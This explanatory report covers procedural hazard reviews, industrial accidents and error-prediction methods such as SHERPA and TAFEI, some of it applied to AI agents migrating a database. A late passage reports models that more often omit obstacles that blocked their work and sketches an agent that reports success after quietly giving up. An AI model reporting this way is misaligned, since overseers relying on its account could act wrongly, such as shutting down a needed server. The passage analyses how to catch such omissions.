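An IEC worksheet that Rausand reproduces divides the intention of each part into a material, a source, an activity and a destination. For the step "fill reactor 1 with reactant A from tank 1", applying "other than" to each element gives the wrong reactant, the wrong tank, the wrong operation (such as draining the reactor) and the wrong reactor. In PII's version, the team applies "other than" once, to the whole action, and has to think of these variations itself. The IEC worksheet also has a column for the person who will deal with each recommendation, which the alkylation worksheet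 lacks.

Studies of batch processes need more guide words for time. Palmer and Chung list eight, which they take from three earlier publications, including a 2000 paper by Mushtaq and Chung on batch processes:

| Guide words | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Early, late | Something happens at the wrong time by the clock |
| Before, after | Something happens at the wrong point in the sequence |
| Quicker, slower | Something happens at the wrong speed |
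| Repeated | Something happens a second time |
| Opposite | Somebody does something the opposite way around |

That research also covered "pipeless" plants, the subject of *The safe design of computer controlled pipeless batch plants* (Mushtaq, 2000). In these plants the reactor moves between stations for steps such as heating and stirring. A reactor that arrives at the wrong time might collide with another, so the schedule affects safety.

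PII's guide words cover some of the same deviations. "Out of sequence" is equivalent to "before", and "more" and "less" include doing a step too fast or too slowly. But none of them refers explicitly to time. An operator could do every step correctly and in the right order, yet leave a reactive mixture standing for two hours between steps. PII has no separate guide word for repetition either, so a team would have to think of someone adding the catalyst twice when it considered "more" or "as well as".

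Rausand gives another set of prompts, adapted from the human-reliability specialist Barry Kirwan, for finding faults in the document. They include "unclear", "step in wrong place", "wrong action" and "incorrect information". "Unclear" might have helped a team spot the problem with "block in" right away. Another list in Rausand's slides covers the conditions around the task, such as too few people, failed communication equipment or bad weather.

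### The Phillips study

The largest procedural study that Bridges and Clark describe followed the 1989 explosion at the Phillips polyethylene works in Pasadena, Texas. A settlement with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, required Phillips to review the hazards of the rebuilt plants in every mode of operation. Bridges, who then worked for another consultancy, led the reviews, so the account comes from one of the people responsible for the work.

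The team studied the first rebuilt plant in 1991 and 1992, always with at least two operators present. It began with about 200 sections of equipment in normal operation, which took three and a half weeks. Then it went through all the procedures for startup, shutdown and maintenance on the running plant, using the seven guide words. The team analysed all of the steps that changed the state of the plant, about 700 in total.

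The work on procedures took 100 hours of meetings over two and a half weeks. Each step took about 8.6 minutes on average, compared with about 42 minutes for a section of equipment. Discussing all seven guide words at every step would have left just over a minute for each word, but the team could skip words that didn't fit, and it presumably spent much longer on dangerous steps than on trivial ones.

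With five to eight people attending, 100 hours of meetings take 500 to 800 hours of staff time. The schedule was also intense. The New South Wales Department of Planning recommends sessions of no more than half a day when a study lasts several days, because the work becomes tedious. Rausand recommends no more than two hours at a time. At four hours a day, the work on procedures would have taken five weeks.

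Many of the team's recommendations were changes to equipment, such as larger relief valves and new interlocks, which prevent an action until conditions are safe. The team also had a couple of sections of the plant redesigned so that errors were harder to make. OSHA approved the report almost immediately.

The settlement also required a separate calculation of the chance of error in clearing a blocked "settling leg" on the reactor, the maintenance task that had led to the explosion. Bridges and Clark report that this showed no need for further recommendations, and they regard it as confirming the HAZOP. It is encouraging that a different method found nothing important, but the calculation covered only one task, which everyone was already watching closely because of the accident, so it provides little evidence about the rest of the 700 steps.

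### Does it take too long?

Many companies do not study their procedures in this way, usually because they say it takes too long. Bridges and Clark reply that companies spend too long studying normal operation, and that if they did that part more efficiently, they could add the procedures and still save time overall. They estimate that a complete study of an existing continuous plant should spend about 65% of its time on normal operation and 35% on procedures for everything else.

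Reviewing procedures took about 42% of the meeting time at Phillips, 26% at the Saudi ethylene plant (five days out of 19) and about 20% at a petrochemical complex in Tianjin, China. The Saudi and Tianjin teams used only the two phrases and what-if. Bridges and Clark estimate that the two phrases would have cut the Phillips work to less than two weeks with "little or no loss of thoroughness", but they made this estimate afterwards and prefer the shorter method.

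The Saudi study shows more clearly what the extra time achieves. The five days on procedures produced 42 recommendations, just over a third of the total. Many only corrected the wording or order of steps, but 14 called for new or better protection against serious accidents. One concerned the startup of the acetylene reactors. Operators had to raise the temperature by 1°C every five minutes, changing the settings by hand while watching for sudden spikes. At that rate, a rise of 60°C takes five hours. The team found no adequate safeguard against a runaway reaction that could burst the reactor, and recommended automatic protection.

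The number of recommendations is a crude measure, since a minor wording change counts as much as a change that prevents an explosion. Still, the team had already spent 14 days studying the equipment without finding these problems, which is a fairly strong argument for spending a few days on the most dangerous procedures. It is much weaker evidence for PII's claim that companies would save time overall, because that depends on how much they can speed up the equipment study without missing hazards.

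Another option is to have a computer do some of the work. *Computer-Aided HAZOP of Batch Processes* (Chung and McCoy, 2004) describes an early version of CHECKOP and gives the cost and repetitiveness of HAZOP as reasons for building it. Applying "no" to the seven-step reactor procedure produces only seven altered versions, each with one step removed. But "before" produces 21 if a step can move to any earlier position, and 1,225 for a procedure of 50 steps. Palmer and Chung warn that without a sensible limit on how far a step can move, the detail could overwhelm the user.

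A human team avoids this by considering only changes that somebody might plausibly make and that would matter. CHECKOP also depends on its model of the plant. Most of its rules dealt with flow, and Palmer and Chung still had to add rules for pressure, temperature and chemical reactions, so it could report that a reactor would not fill but could not warn that a reactor without cooling might run away.

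## Accidents during startup, shutdown and maintenance, and what the reviews missed

The main argument for taking days to review procedures is that many serious accidents happen during non-routine operation, such as startup, shutdown and maintenance on a running plant. Bridges and Clark list 47 major accidents from 1987 to 2010 and classify 31 of them, or 66%, as non-routine. By their estimate, most continuous plants are shut down for 5% of the year or less. They conclude that a major accident is 30 to 50 times more likely at these times than in normal operation.

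### How much more dangerous is it?

The ratio compares accidents per unit of time. If non-routine operation takes up 5% of the time, it is:

(31 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (16 ÷ 0.95) = 620 ÷ 16.8 ≈ 37

This depends heavily on the 5%. If the true share were 10%, the ratio would be about 17. The 5% also covers only the time that plants spend shut down, but eight of the 31 accidents happened during maintenance on plants that were still running. Counting those eight as accidents in running time reduces the ratio to 18. Some of the plants were also batch plants, where cleaning a reactor may be part of every working day.

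Bridges and Clark also do not explain how they chose the accidents, which they call a random selection. Bridges and Marshall (2016), in *Necessity of Performing Hazard Evaluations (PHAs) of Non-normal Modes of Operation*, call the same accidents the 47 largest of the period and put the non-routine share at 69%. "Largest" seems wrong, because one entry is an acid release that caused no deaths or injuries. The choice of accidents matters because PII sells studies of non-routine operation. PII also polled more than 50 clients, who said that 70% of their moderate and major accidents happened during non-routine operation, but its clients may not be typical.

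Other counts give much lower ratios. OSHA's *Industry Accident History* summarises the insurance broker Marsh & McLennan's survey of the industry's 150 costliest accidents between 1959 and 1988. Only 24% happened outside normal operation, even including accidents at idle plants. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, gives two more estimates in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). One is from the oil company Amoco, and the other is from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body.

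| Source of the estimate | Data | Ratio to normal operation |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges and Clark | 47 major accidents, 1987–2010 | 37, assuming 5% of the time |
| Marsh & McLennan | 150 costliest accidents, 1959–1988 | 6, assuming 5% of the time |
| Amoco | 15 years of its own incidents | 10, for startups |
| CCPS | A later edition of the Marsh & McLennan survey | 5, for startups |

The second and last estimates both come from Marsh & McLennan, so they are not independent. Still, a ratio of 5 to 10 seems better supported than one of 30 to 50. Human error causes only part of the extra danger. Marsh & McLennan point out that temperature, flow and pressure change quickly at these times and may push equipment past its design limits.

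Two other counts are harder to compare. Of the 27 petrochemical accidents with deaths or injuries that OSHA investigated in 1989, 77% involved people doing their regular jobs, but a regular job can be maintenance. *A study of maintenance-related major accident cases in the 21st century* (Okoh and Haugen, 2014) linked maintenance to 44% of 183 major accidents, but it counted maintenance as a cause, whatever the plant was doing at the time.

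Errors in procedures also happen in routine operation. The American Industrial Hygiene Association (AIHA, 2023) describes an explosion at the resin maker Yenkin-Majestic that killed one employee and seriously injured eight. An operator had added solvent to a kettle of resin while the agitator was off, contrary to the procedure. When the agitator started, the solvent vaporised and hot vapour escaped through a badly designed hatch. A company that studied only its startup and maintenance procedures could miss a hazard like this.

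Accident investigations can show why earlier reviews didn't prevent an accident. Sometimes the company never reviewed the procedure, or studied only the equipment. Sometimes it found the hazard but did nothing effective about it. A procedural HAZOP could help in the first two cases, but would do little for a company that ignores its findings.

### Phillips and La Porte: procedures nobody reviewed

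At the Phillips plant in Pasadena, polyethylene particles settled into pipes called settling legs, which often clogged. To clear a leg while the reactor kept running, a Phillips operator closed the valve above it and disconnected the air hoses that powered the valve. Contractors then took the leg apart and removed the plug. OSHA notes that nothing else would stop gas from escaping if the valve opened during this work.

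Before lunch on 23 October 1989, contractors removed part of a plug from one leg. Shortly after they resumed work, the valve opened and released about 85,000 pounds of flammable gas, nearly everything in the reactor, within seconds. The gas exploded less than two minutes later. According to OSHA's *Interagency Coordination*, part of its report on the accident, somebody had reconnected the air hoses the wrong way round, so the valve would open even when its switch was set to "closed".

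Phillips had not carried out a process hazard analysis (the American term for a systematic study such as a HAZOP) at its polyethylene plants. It had a safer general procedure for opening pipes containing hydrocarbons, but did not require workers to use it on settling legs. The procedure they used instead did not provide for a second valve as a backup or an adequate way to lock the first. OSHA also found that Phillips's own safety staff and outside consultants had already reported unsafe conditions and the company had not acted, so a hazard analysis might not have changed much.

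Phillips disputed that anyone could have opened the valve inadvertently. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Phillips Homes In on Pasadena Blast Cause*, the company argued that someone would have had to reconnect both hoses, open the valves on the air line and remove a mechanical stop. Phillips saw no plausible reason for a worker to do this deliberately. A review team might have reasoned the same way before the accident, especially since HAZOP teams traditionally don't consider several failures at once. The team would have done better to ask what would happen if the valve opened for any reason.

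Sources also disagree about the death toll. Bridges and Clark give 24, but OSHA gives 23, counting 22 people found dead at the site and one who died in hospital. The higher figure may come from an early US Fire Administration report, quoted in US Deadly Events' *1989 — Oct 23, Gas Leak Explosion, Phillips Petroleum Company, Pasadena, TX*, that listed 23 known dead and one missing.

In a more recent accident, there was no procedure for a review team to apply guide words to. CSB (2023) investigated the accident, which happened in July 2021 at LyondellBasell's complex in La Porte, Texas, while three contract workers were removing an actuator, the device that operates a valve. LyondellBasell's staff had worked out how to isolate a leaking pipe and had told the contractor's supervisors. But according to AIHA (2023), the company had no procedure for removing the actuator, and nobody had trained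 the workers to do it.

### Texas City: a review of the equipment

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators were starting up a 170-foot tower that separated liquid hydrocarbons into lighter and heavier parts. The table compares some of the steps in the startup procedure with what people did, according to the CSB.

| Procedure | What people did |
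|---|---|
| Check all alarms and instruments | A supervisor stopped the checks for lack of time, then initialled the step as complete |
| Fill the tower until the level gauge reads 50%, or about 6.5 feet | The night operator filled it until the gauge read 99%; the liquid was really at about 13 feet, beyond the gauge's range |
| Set the outlet valve to automatic so that liquid flows to storage | The day operator closed it, believing that the instructions were not to send liquid to storage |
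| Heat the liquid by no more than 50°F an hour | The temperature rose by 73°F an hour |

For about three hours, liquid flowed into the tower and little or none flowed out. The gauge was wrongly calibrated, so its reading fell from 97% to 79% while the liquid rose to more than 150 feet. A separate high-level alarm had also failed. Shortly after 1 p.m., liquid spilled over the top of the tower, forced open the relief valves and shot out of a vent stack. Vapour from the liquid ignited about six minutes later.

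BP and the refinery's previous owner had carried out HAZOPs of the unit in 1993, 1998 and 2003. None identified that overfilling the tower could force liquid through the relief valves and into the vent system. The 1993 team had listed the level instruments as a safeguard against overfilling, and a separate safety review cited them as a reason to think that overfilling wasn't credible.

Bridges and Clark blame the focus on continuous operation. By their account, the team assumed that instruments on neighbouring units would reveal a high level, and that operators would see it in the tower's sight glass on their rounds. But levels in the neighbouring units often swing during startup, and operators routinely filled the tower beyond the gauge's range. The CSB also found that the sight glass had been too dirty to read for several years.

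Bridges and Clark think a study of the startup procedure would probably have identified the high-level switch as critical. The team might then have recommended moving it higher up the tower and having it shut off the feed automatically. Bridges and Clark made this judgement in hindsight, knowing which safeguards had failed, but it is still fairly plausible. Applying "more" to the step about filling the tower leads directly to overfilling, and an operator on the team could have explained how crews really did the step. PII also reports a similar case that doesn't rely on hindsight. At a urea plant in the Gulf, a team studying procedures recommended a second level transmitter to prevent a reactor from overflowing, a few days after the equipment study had missed the hazard.

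But the Texas City HAZOPs also failed to identify fast heating or a blocked outlet as possible causes of high pressure, which a good study of the equipment should have done. The 1998 and 2003 teams did not consider earlier incidents at the unit either. Similar teams reviewing the startup procedure might simply have listed the same faulty instruments as safeguards. They would not have analysed the alarm check under Bridges and Clark's own rule, because skipping that step only removes a layer of protection. The written procedure also covered one continuous startup, whereas the night crew stopped partway and left the day crew to finish with almost no record of the work already done.

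### Illiopolis: a known hazard

Formosa Plastics made PVC at Illiopolis, Illinois, in reactors arranged in groups of four. Operators controlled the reactions from an upper floor and opened the bottom valves from a lower one. On 23 April 2004, an operator cleaning one reactor went downstairs to drain it but apparently went to the one in the same position in a different group. That reactor was full, hot and under pressure.

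A safety interlock kept the reactor's bottom valve shut. Operators did not normally carry radios, so they had to climb the stairs to check the reactor's status. The operator, who probably thought the reactor contained only cleaning water and the valve was faulty, used an emergency air hose to override the interlock. Flammable vinyl chloride escaped and exploded, killing five workers, including the operator. The CSB (2007) reconstructed these events from interviews with survivors and the positions of the valves and hoses.

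The plant's previous owner, Borden Chemical, had studied the hazards twice. In 1992, a team examined the emergency procedure that the override was meant for. It recommended having a supervisor witness every use of an override and replacing the air hose with a system that needed the supervisor's key. Borden implemented neither. In 1999, another team considered the possibility that somebody would empty a reactor by mistake during a reaction, which had already happened at least once. It recognised that this could cause a fire and injuries, but accepted the interlock, procedures and training as adequate safeguards. Neither team studied the cleaning procedure, where the guideword "other than" might have led them to ask what would happen if an operator went to the wrong reactor.

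About two months before the explosion, an operator had used the air hose without permission and emptied the wrong reactor into a tank. Formosa set a deadline of 1 April for redesigning the override, but its staff could not agree on a design, and the explosion came 22 days after the deadline.

The CSB suggests that a study of the cleaning procedure might have led Borden to install a stronger safeguard, such as a system of locks and keys. The study would also have had to consider how people might use the keys. In 2005, Formosa's plant in Delaware City had locks on its bottom valves, and the cleaning operator and control-room operator each held one key. The control-room operator handed over the second key, and the cleaning operator unlocked the wrong reactor.

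### What regulators require

US regulators have long wanted companies to study every mode of operation, but the wording of their rules is open to argument. OSHA's process safety rule, issued in 1992, requires an analysis to cover "the hazards of the process" and human factors, and an appendix mentions non-routine activities. Bridges and OSHA's Marshall argue that the rule covers all modes because it makes no exceptions. Many companies have replied that OSHA never told them to study non-routine procedures.

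Some authorities have said more clearly that reviews should cover procedures. Kentucky's regulator cited Ashland Oil in 1993 after a heater exploded during startup, because the company's analysis had covered only normal operation. In the settlement, Ashland agreed to rewrite its procedures and analyse deviations from their steps. The Environmental Protection Agency's rule explicitly mentions procedures as well as equipment. Contra Costa County in California goes further by requiring companies to study their procedures for missed or out-of-sequence steps. After a fatal explosion during a startup at Bayer CropScience in 2008, the CSB also called for step-by-step analysis of tasks that depend heavily on operators' decisions.

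These demands have had limited effect. Bridges and Marshall estimate that only about 20% of the largest chemical, petrochemical and refining companies have taken up such studies. All three Texas City HAZOPs came after OSHA's rule, and EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) reports that the board criticised OSHA for failing to enforce the rule at refineries.

### What would show that the reviews prevent accidents?

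Accident investigations reveal hazards that reviews missed, but they leave out the accidents that reviews prevented and the plants that had poor reviews and no accident. A single plant's history is also weak evidence of how well reviews work. In March 2000, an explosion killed a worker at the Phillips complex where Bridges had led a procedural HAZOP in the early 1990s. This does not show that the study failed, because the complex had several plants and the study may not have covered the one that exploded. ISHN's *OSHA hits Phillips Chemical with $2.5 million in proposed penalties* (2000) also says that lax safety training played a key role.

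Changes to equipment are better evidence than the number of recommendations. Bridges and Clark describe a complex with more than 3,000 relief valves, where about 3% (roughly 90) needed resizing because of hazards found only by analyzing non-routine operation. Some of those valves might never have faced those hazards.

Researchers could test the claim about Texas City more fairly by giving review teams the procedures and drawings of several units, some of which later had accidents. Half the teams would review the equipment and half the procedures, without knowing which units had accidents. The researchers would then compare how often each group recommended a safeguard that would have stopped the accident, and how many unnecessary changes it proposed.

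Comparing accident rates would be more direct, but major accidents are rare. Suppose a plant without reviews has one every 500 years on average, and reviews halve the rate. Researchers would need to follow 1,000 plants with reviews and 1,000 without for ten years to expect 10 accidents in the first group and 20 in the second.

Smaller warning signs are much more common than accidents. In 18 of the 19 Texas City startups between April 2000 and March 2005, the tower's level went outside the gauge's range, its pressure went outside the alarm limits, or both. The control computer recorded these departures, but according to the CSB, engineers and supervisors said they were unaware of them. A company with many units could review their startup procedures in random order and see whether such departures became less common in the units already reviewed.

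## Predicting errors step by step: SHERPA and related techniques

Several of the errors at Texas City were failures to check information or pass it on. A supervisor cut short the alarm checks, and the night crew left the day crew almost no record of its work. A team could stretch guide words such as "skip" and "part of" to cover these errors, but Bridges and Clark's rule would exclude the checks from the analysis. The Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA) has separate lists of errors for actions, checks and messages. Embrey introduced it in 1986 for industries such as nuclear power and petrochemicals, and analysts have since applied it to airliners, vending machines and car radios.

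### How SHERPA works

Salmon, Stanton and Walker (2003), in *Human Factors Design Methods Review*, set out the method as eight steps:

1. Write an HTA of the task.
2. Take a step from the lowest level of the HTA and classify it as action, retrieval, checking, selection or communication.
3. Go through the error modes for that class (the ways in which such a step can go wrong), and describe each one that is credible.
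4. Work out the consequences of each error.
5. Look for a later step at which the person could put the error right. If there isn't one, write "none".
6. Rate the likelihood of the error as low, medium or high.
7. Mark the error as critical if it would lead to a serious incident.
8. Suggest remedies, which may be changes to equipment, training, procedures or the organisation.

The analyst repeats this from step 2 until no lowest-level steps remain. The table gives all 24 error modes.

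| Class | Example | Error modes |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pressing a button | A1 too long or too short; A2 mistimed; A3 in the wrong direction; A4 too little or too much; A5 misaligned; A6 right operation on the wrong object; A7 wrong operation on the right object; A8 omitted; A9 incomplete; A10 wrong operation on the wrong object |
| Retrieval | Reading a screen or manual | R1 information not obtained; R2 wrong information obtained; R3 retrieval incomplete |
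| Checking | Making a procedural check | C1 omitted; C2 incomplete; C3 right check on the wrong object; C4 wrong check on the right object; C5 mistimed; C6 wrong check on the wrong object |
| Selection | Choosing one alternative over another | S1 omitted; S2 wrong selection |
| Communication | Talking to somebody | I1 information not communicated; I2 wrong information communicated; I3 communication incomplete |

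Classifying a step saves time because the analyst considers ten error modes for an action and only two for a selection, instead of all 24. But a doubtful classification can lead the analyst to miss errors. In an analysis of programming a video recorder, which Salmon and colleagues reproduce, entering the start time is classified as communication, so the analyst considered entering no time or the wrong time. The action modes would also have prompted the analyst to consider entering it at the wrong moment.

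The analyst also has to decide which errors are credible. Of the 21 errors in the video recorder analysis, 12 are omitted actions. One of these is failing to press the "day" button, but the list does not include pressing it too many times, which would presumably also record the wrong day. In *Error by design*, Stanton and Baber say that the aim is to predict the most likely or most annoying errors, not necessarily all of them. That is reasonable for a video recorder, but in a chemical plant the analyst also needs to include unlikely errors that could kill someone.

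### A completed example

In *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*, Harris, Stanton and colleagues applied the technique to an automatic landing. In step 3.2.2, the pilot turns a knob to give the autopilot a new airspeed. The table shows two of the errors they list for this step.

| | Wrong direction (A3) | Wrong object (A6) |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Pilot turns the speed knob the wrong way | Pilot enters the speed with the heading knob |
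| Consequence | Plane speeds up instead of slowing down | Autopilot tries to turn to a heading equal to the speed, and the plane leaves its descent path |
| Recovery | Step 3.2.1 | Immediate |
| Likelihood | Medium | Medium |
| Criticality | Medium | High |
| Remedies | Clearer labels; a sound that indicates whether the speed is going up or down | Better labels; more space between the knobs |

Harris and colleagues rate criticality on three levels, whereas Salmon and colleagues mark an error only as critical or not. The recovery entry for A3 is odd because step 3.2.1, a check of the current airspeed, comes just before the error in what seems to be the same HTA, printed by Salmon and colleagues. The pilot would have to repeat that check or wait for the next one at 3.4.1.

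The likelihood ratings also look too low. Harris and colleagues define "medium" likelihood as an error having happened once or twice. But when they surveyed 46 pilots of this aircraft type, 78% said they had adjusted the heading knob instead of the speed knob, and 39% had turned the speed knob the wrong way. Errors like these seldom appear in accident or incident reports, so an analyst who relies on reports may not know how common they are.

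Probability is harder to rate for new systems. Under the rule that Salmon and colleagues give, an error that has never been known to occur is rated "low", so every error at a newly built plant or by an AI model released last week would start as "low". A reviewer would do better to write "unknown" in such cases.

SHERPA is fairly quick for small tasks. Analysts studying a car radio needed about three hours of training, or twice that if they also had to learn HTA, and the analysis then took them an average of two hours and 40 minutes. Salmon and colleagues warn that it becomes tedious for complex tasks. They also point out that the remedies stay close to the existing design. For example, analysts who go through the steps for programming a video recorder will suggest better buttons and prompts, but not a recorder that needs no programming.

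### Techniques with different prompts

Three related techniques also start from an HTA but change the prompts or how the analyst uses the answers. The table shows how published examples of each technique deal with a pilot who turns the heading knob instead of the speed knob.

| Technique | Prompt | Causes recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHERPA | Right operation on the wrong object | None | Better labels and more space between the knobs |
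| Human Error HAZOP | Other than | Pilot is busy with another landing task; "pilot inadequacy" | Clearer labels and an overspeed warning |
| HEIST | A question about acting on the wrong object | Pilot mistakes the position of a control, or confuses similar ones | Better design of controls and displays, training and clear labels |
| Human Error Template | Task executed on the wrong interface element | None | A pass or fail for the control |

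**Human Error HAZOP** is the technique closest to the studies in earlier sections. A team applies ten guide words that Whalley devised in 1988: "not done", "less than", "more than", "as well as", "other than", "repeated", "sooner than", "later than", "mis-ordered" and "part of". The team also applies them to checks. Unlike PII's list, this one has separate guide words for repetition and lateness. In the landing example, "later than" identifies an error in which the pilot checks the distance from the runway too late and is flying too fast for that stage of the approach. The causes are less useful, since "pilot inadequacy" explains no more than "operator error" does.

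Kirwan's Human Error Identification in Systems Tool (**HEIST**), published in 1994, uses questions instead of guide words. The analyst places each step in one or more of eight classes, which range from noticing a signal to carrying out a procedure, and works through a table of questions for each class. Every question concerns one of six conditions that affect performance: time, the interface, training and experience, procedures, the organisation of the task, or its complexity. For example, one question about time is whether the operator could fail to act soon enough. The table links this to an omission, to causes such as poor coordination within the crew, and to remedies such as team training.

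HEIST therefore leads the analyst from an error to its possible causes. SHERPA no longer does this, because later users dropped the psychological mechanisms in Embrey's original version. HEIST's classes also cover interpreting a situation and choosing a goal, which SHERPA's five classes do not. But Salmon and colleagues found many of HEIST's questions repetitive and its remedies too general to be useful. A designer can't tell from advice such as "good system feedback" what to change.

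The **Human Error Template** (HET) is for flight decks. A 1996 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration criticised the design of modern cockpits and recommended checking new ones for features that encourage error. HET's developers collected error modes from existing techniques and compared them with errors that pilots had actually made. They settled on twelve:

- fail to execute
- execution incomplete
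- executed in the wrong direction
- wrong task executed
- task repeated
- executed on the wrong interface element
- executed too early
- executed too late
- executed too much
- executed too little
- misread information
- other

The analyst applies all twelve error modes to every step, without classifying the step first. In a trial on an HTA with 32 lowest-level steps, people took an average of 62 minutes, or less than ten seconds for each combination of step and mode. HEIST took an average of 110 minutes in the same trial.

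HET ends with a pass/fail decision on the control or display involved, which fails if an error is high in both likelihood and criticality. *Predicting design-induced error in the cockpit* (Stanton, Harris and colleagues, 2010) presents this as a formal way for manufacturers to show regulators that they have considered human error.

A pass-or-fail rule is easy to audit, but this one is too lenient. Harris and colleagues rated the heading knob medium for likelihood and high for criticality, so it would pass, although most of the pilots in their survey had used it by mistake. The rule also passes any error with a low likelihood, however severe. An agent that deletes the wrong database once in 10,000 runs would presumably pass, whereas Annett and Duncan's rule of multiplying probability by cost would flag it.

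Work on predicting pilots' errors continues. In December 2024, a working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association submitted *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* to regulators in the United States, Europe, Canada and Brazil.

### TAFEI: what the machine allows

All of these techniques start with a step and list the ways it could go wrong. For an HTA of 32 steps, a HET analyst has 384 combinations of step and error type to consider, many of them far-fetched. Task Analysis for Error Identification (TAFEI) narrows the search by identifying which actions the machine makes possible. In *Validating TAFEI*, Stanton and Baber call SHERPA "divergent" and TAFEI "convergent".

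The analyst writes an HTA of what the person does, draws a diagram of the states the machine can be in, and matches the actions to the changes of state they cause. The analyst then makes a matrix with every state along both sides and marks each transition as legal (possible, and a step towards the goal), illegal (possible but undesirable, and so a predicted error) or impossible.

Salmon and colleagues give the example of boiling water in a simple electric kettle. In this version of their matrix, a dash marks an impossible transition.

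| From | To filled | To on | To heating | To boiling | To off | To pouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Legal | Illegal: switch on an empty kettle | – | – | – | Illegal: pour from an empty kettle |
| Filled | | Legal | – | – | – | Illegal: pour cold water |
| On | | | Legal | – | – | Illegal: pour before it boils |
| Heating | | | | Legal | – | Illegal: pour before it boils |
| Boiling | | | | Illegal: leave it boiling | Legal | Illegal: pour before switching it off |
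| Off | | | | | | Legal |

The designer then tries to make the illegal transitions impossible. A switch that cuts off the power when the water boils stops anyone from leaving the kettle boiling. Transparent walls, another suggested remedy, are weaker because they only make it easier to notice that the kettle is empty.

The errors an analyst can predict with the matrix are limited by the states they choose to include. The published matrix has no state for an overfilled kettle, so the analyst would not predict that someone might add too much water, an error that SHERPA's "too little or too much" would suggest. It also leaves out backward moves, such as switching the kettle off before it boils.

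The SHERPA and TAFEI analyses of the video recorder each ended with six basic types of error, but the results differed noticeably. TAFEI found that the machine could be switched off accidentally, which SHERPA missed because no step in the HTA involves switching it off. SHERPA found that the clock could be wrong and that the cassette could be inserted the wrong way round. TAFEI missed both, apparently because its diagram did not include the clock's accuracy or the cassette's orientation as states. These results support the advice of Salmon and colleagues to use more than one technique.

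TAFEI's narrower search seems to reduce false predictions. Stanton and Baber report false-alarm rates of about 3% for novices using TAFEI and 20% for novices using SHERPA, though a later section considers how much can be concluded from these figures. But the matrix grows with the square of the number of states. The kettle's seven states need 49 cells, the video recorder's 11 need 121, and a machine with 50 states would need 2,500. TAFEI also works best when one person uses one device in separate steps. One attempt to apply it to airliners found that no state diagrams existed for Boeing or Airbus aircraft.

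An agent that works with several tools while customers and other programs change the same data fits these conditions poorly. TAFEI could still help with a small part of a plan. In the database plan, the direct transition from "the application uses the old database" to "the old database is gone" is illegal. It becomes impossible if the server refuses to delete a database that still has programs connected, and the reviewer can then concentrate on whether the agent has permission to override the refusal.

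### Which classes fit an agent's steps?

SHERPA's five classes transfer to agents fairly well. The examples below are illustrative and come from the database plan, with a few steps added.

| Class | Agent's step | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Copy the last changes | Wrong direction: the agent copies from the new database to the old one and overwrites recent orders |
| Retrieval | List the programs that write to the old database | Incomplete: the tool returns the first 100 programs, and the agent takes them for the whole list |
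| Checking | Test that the backup restores | Right check on the wrong object: the agent tests last month's backup |
| Selection | Choose the server to copy to | Wrong selection: the agent picks a test server with a similar name |
| Communication | Report the result | Incomplete: the agent does not mention that the row counts differed |

Most of SHERPA's action error modes, including "wrong direction", apply to software as well as to knobs and valves. "Misaligned" is less useful, though it could describe values placed one column to the left of where they belong. The most important gap is that SHERPA has no error mode for repeating an action. If a payment tool sends the money but the connection drops before it confirms, the agent may call the tool again and pay twice. A reviewer should borrow "repeated" from Human Error HAZOP or HET to cover this.

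Retrieval steps are easy to overlook because they change nothing. The team at Phillips analysed only the steps that changed the state of the plant, and a reviewer who did the same for an agent would ignore most of its reading and searching. Yet in the example above, a retrieval error would lead the agent to stop writes from only 100 programs, while any others continued to change the old database. The reviewer could find this error by applying "part of" to the retrieval step, but only if they chose to examine that step.

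Bridges and Clark's advice to leave out checks is also riskier for agents. A check on the wrong object can do more harm than no check, because it gives the agent a reason to go ahead. For example, an agent that has restored last month's backup may delete the old database without having a usable copy of this month's orders. Comparing row counts in step 5 is weak because it is a "wrong check on the right object".

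The steps could be difficult to classify consistently. The video recorder analysis treated entering a time as communication, while Harris and colleagues treated entering an airspeed as an action. Every tool call sends information to a program, so under the first approach nearly everything an agent does would be communication. It seems better to classify a call by its effect. A call that changes something outside the agent is an action, one that only brings back information is retrieval, and one that tells something to a person or another agent is communication. The reviewer can put a call that does two of these things in both classes, as HEIST allows.

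SHERPA's communication class covers a failure that OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). The two new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's tests of whether models behave as intended, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. SHERPA's category for this is "information not communicated", or "communication incomplete" if the rest of the report was accurate. The consequences depend on what the reader does next. If the database agent gives up because the counts still differ but reports only that writes have resumed, an engineer might assume that the move succeeded and shut down the old server.

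A reviewer using SHERPA could easily miss this error in the database HTA, because the instruction to "stop and report" appears only in the ordering rules and SHERPA applies to the lowest-level steps. The reviewer would first have to make the report a step of its own, with a completion condition such as "the report names every check that failed and every step the agent did not finish". OpenAI says that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. In SHERPA, that remedy would count as a change to procedures, and it still depends on the agent following the instructions. A stronger remedy would be for the software that runs the agent to add failed tool calls to the report automatically.

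## What an error looks like and what causes it

A reviewer using SHERPA can predict that an agent might skip the test of a backup, but the technique doesn't address why. In 1993 the psychologist Erik Hollnagel borrowed two terms from genetics to distinguish an error's form from its cause. The phenotype of an erroneous action is its observable form, such as a missing step, and the genotype is its underlying cause, such as forgetting. According to Bolton, Hollnagel originally intended the phenotypes for software that detects errors while people work. Such software can record which controls an operator uses and when, but not what the operator is thinking.

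### Forms that an observer can see

Hollnagel lists nine "zero-order" phenotypes, each of which an observer can detect by comparing a single action with the intended sequence. The illustrative examples come from the database plan.

| Phenotype | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Premature start | Starting an action too early | Agent starts copying the last changes while some programs are still writing |
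| Delayed start | Starting too late | Agent stops writes, then waits an hour before copying |
| Premature finish | Finishing too soon | Agent stops copying while changes remain |
| Delayed completion | Finishing too late | Agent keeps comparing row counts long after they match, with writes still off |
| Omission | Not performing an action | Agent never tests the backup |
| Jump forward | Performing an action that belongs later | Agent deletes the old database before switching the application |
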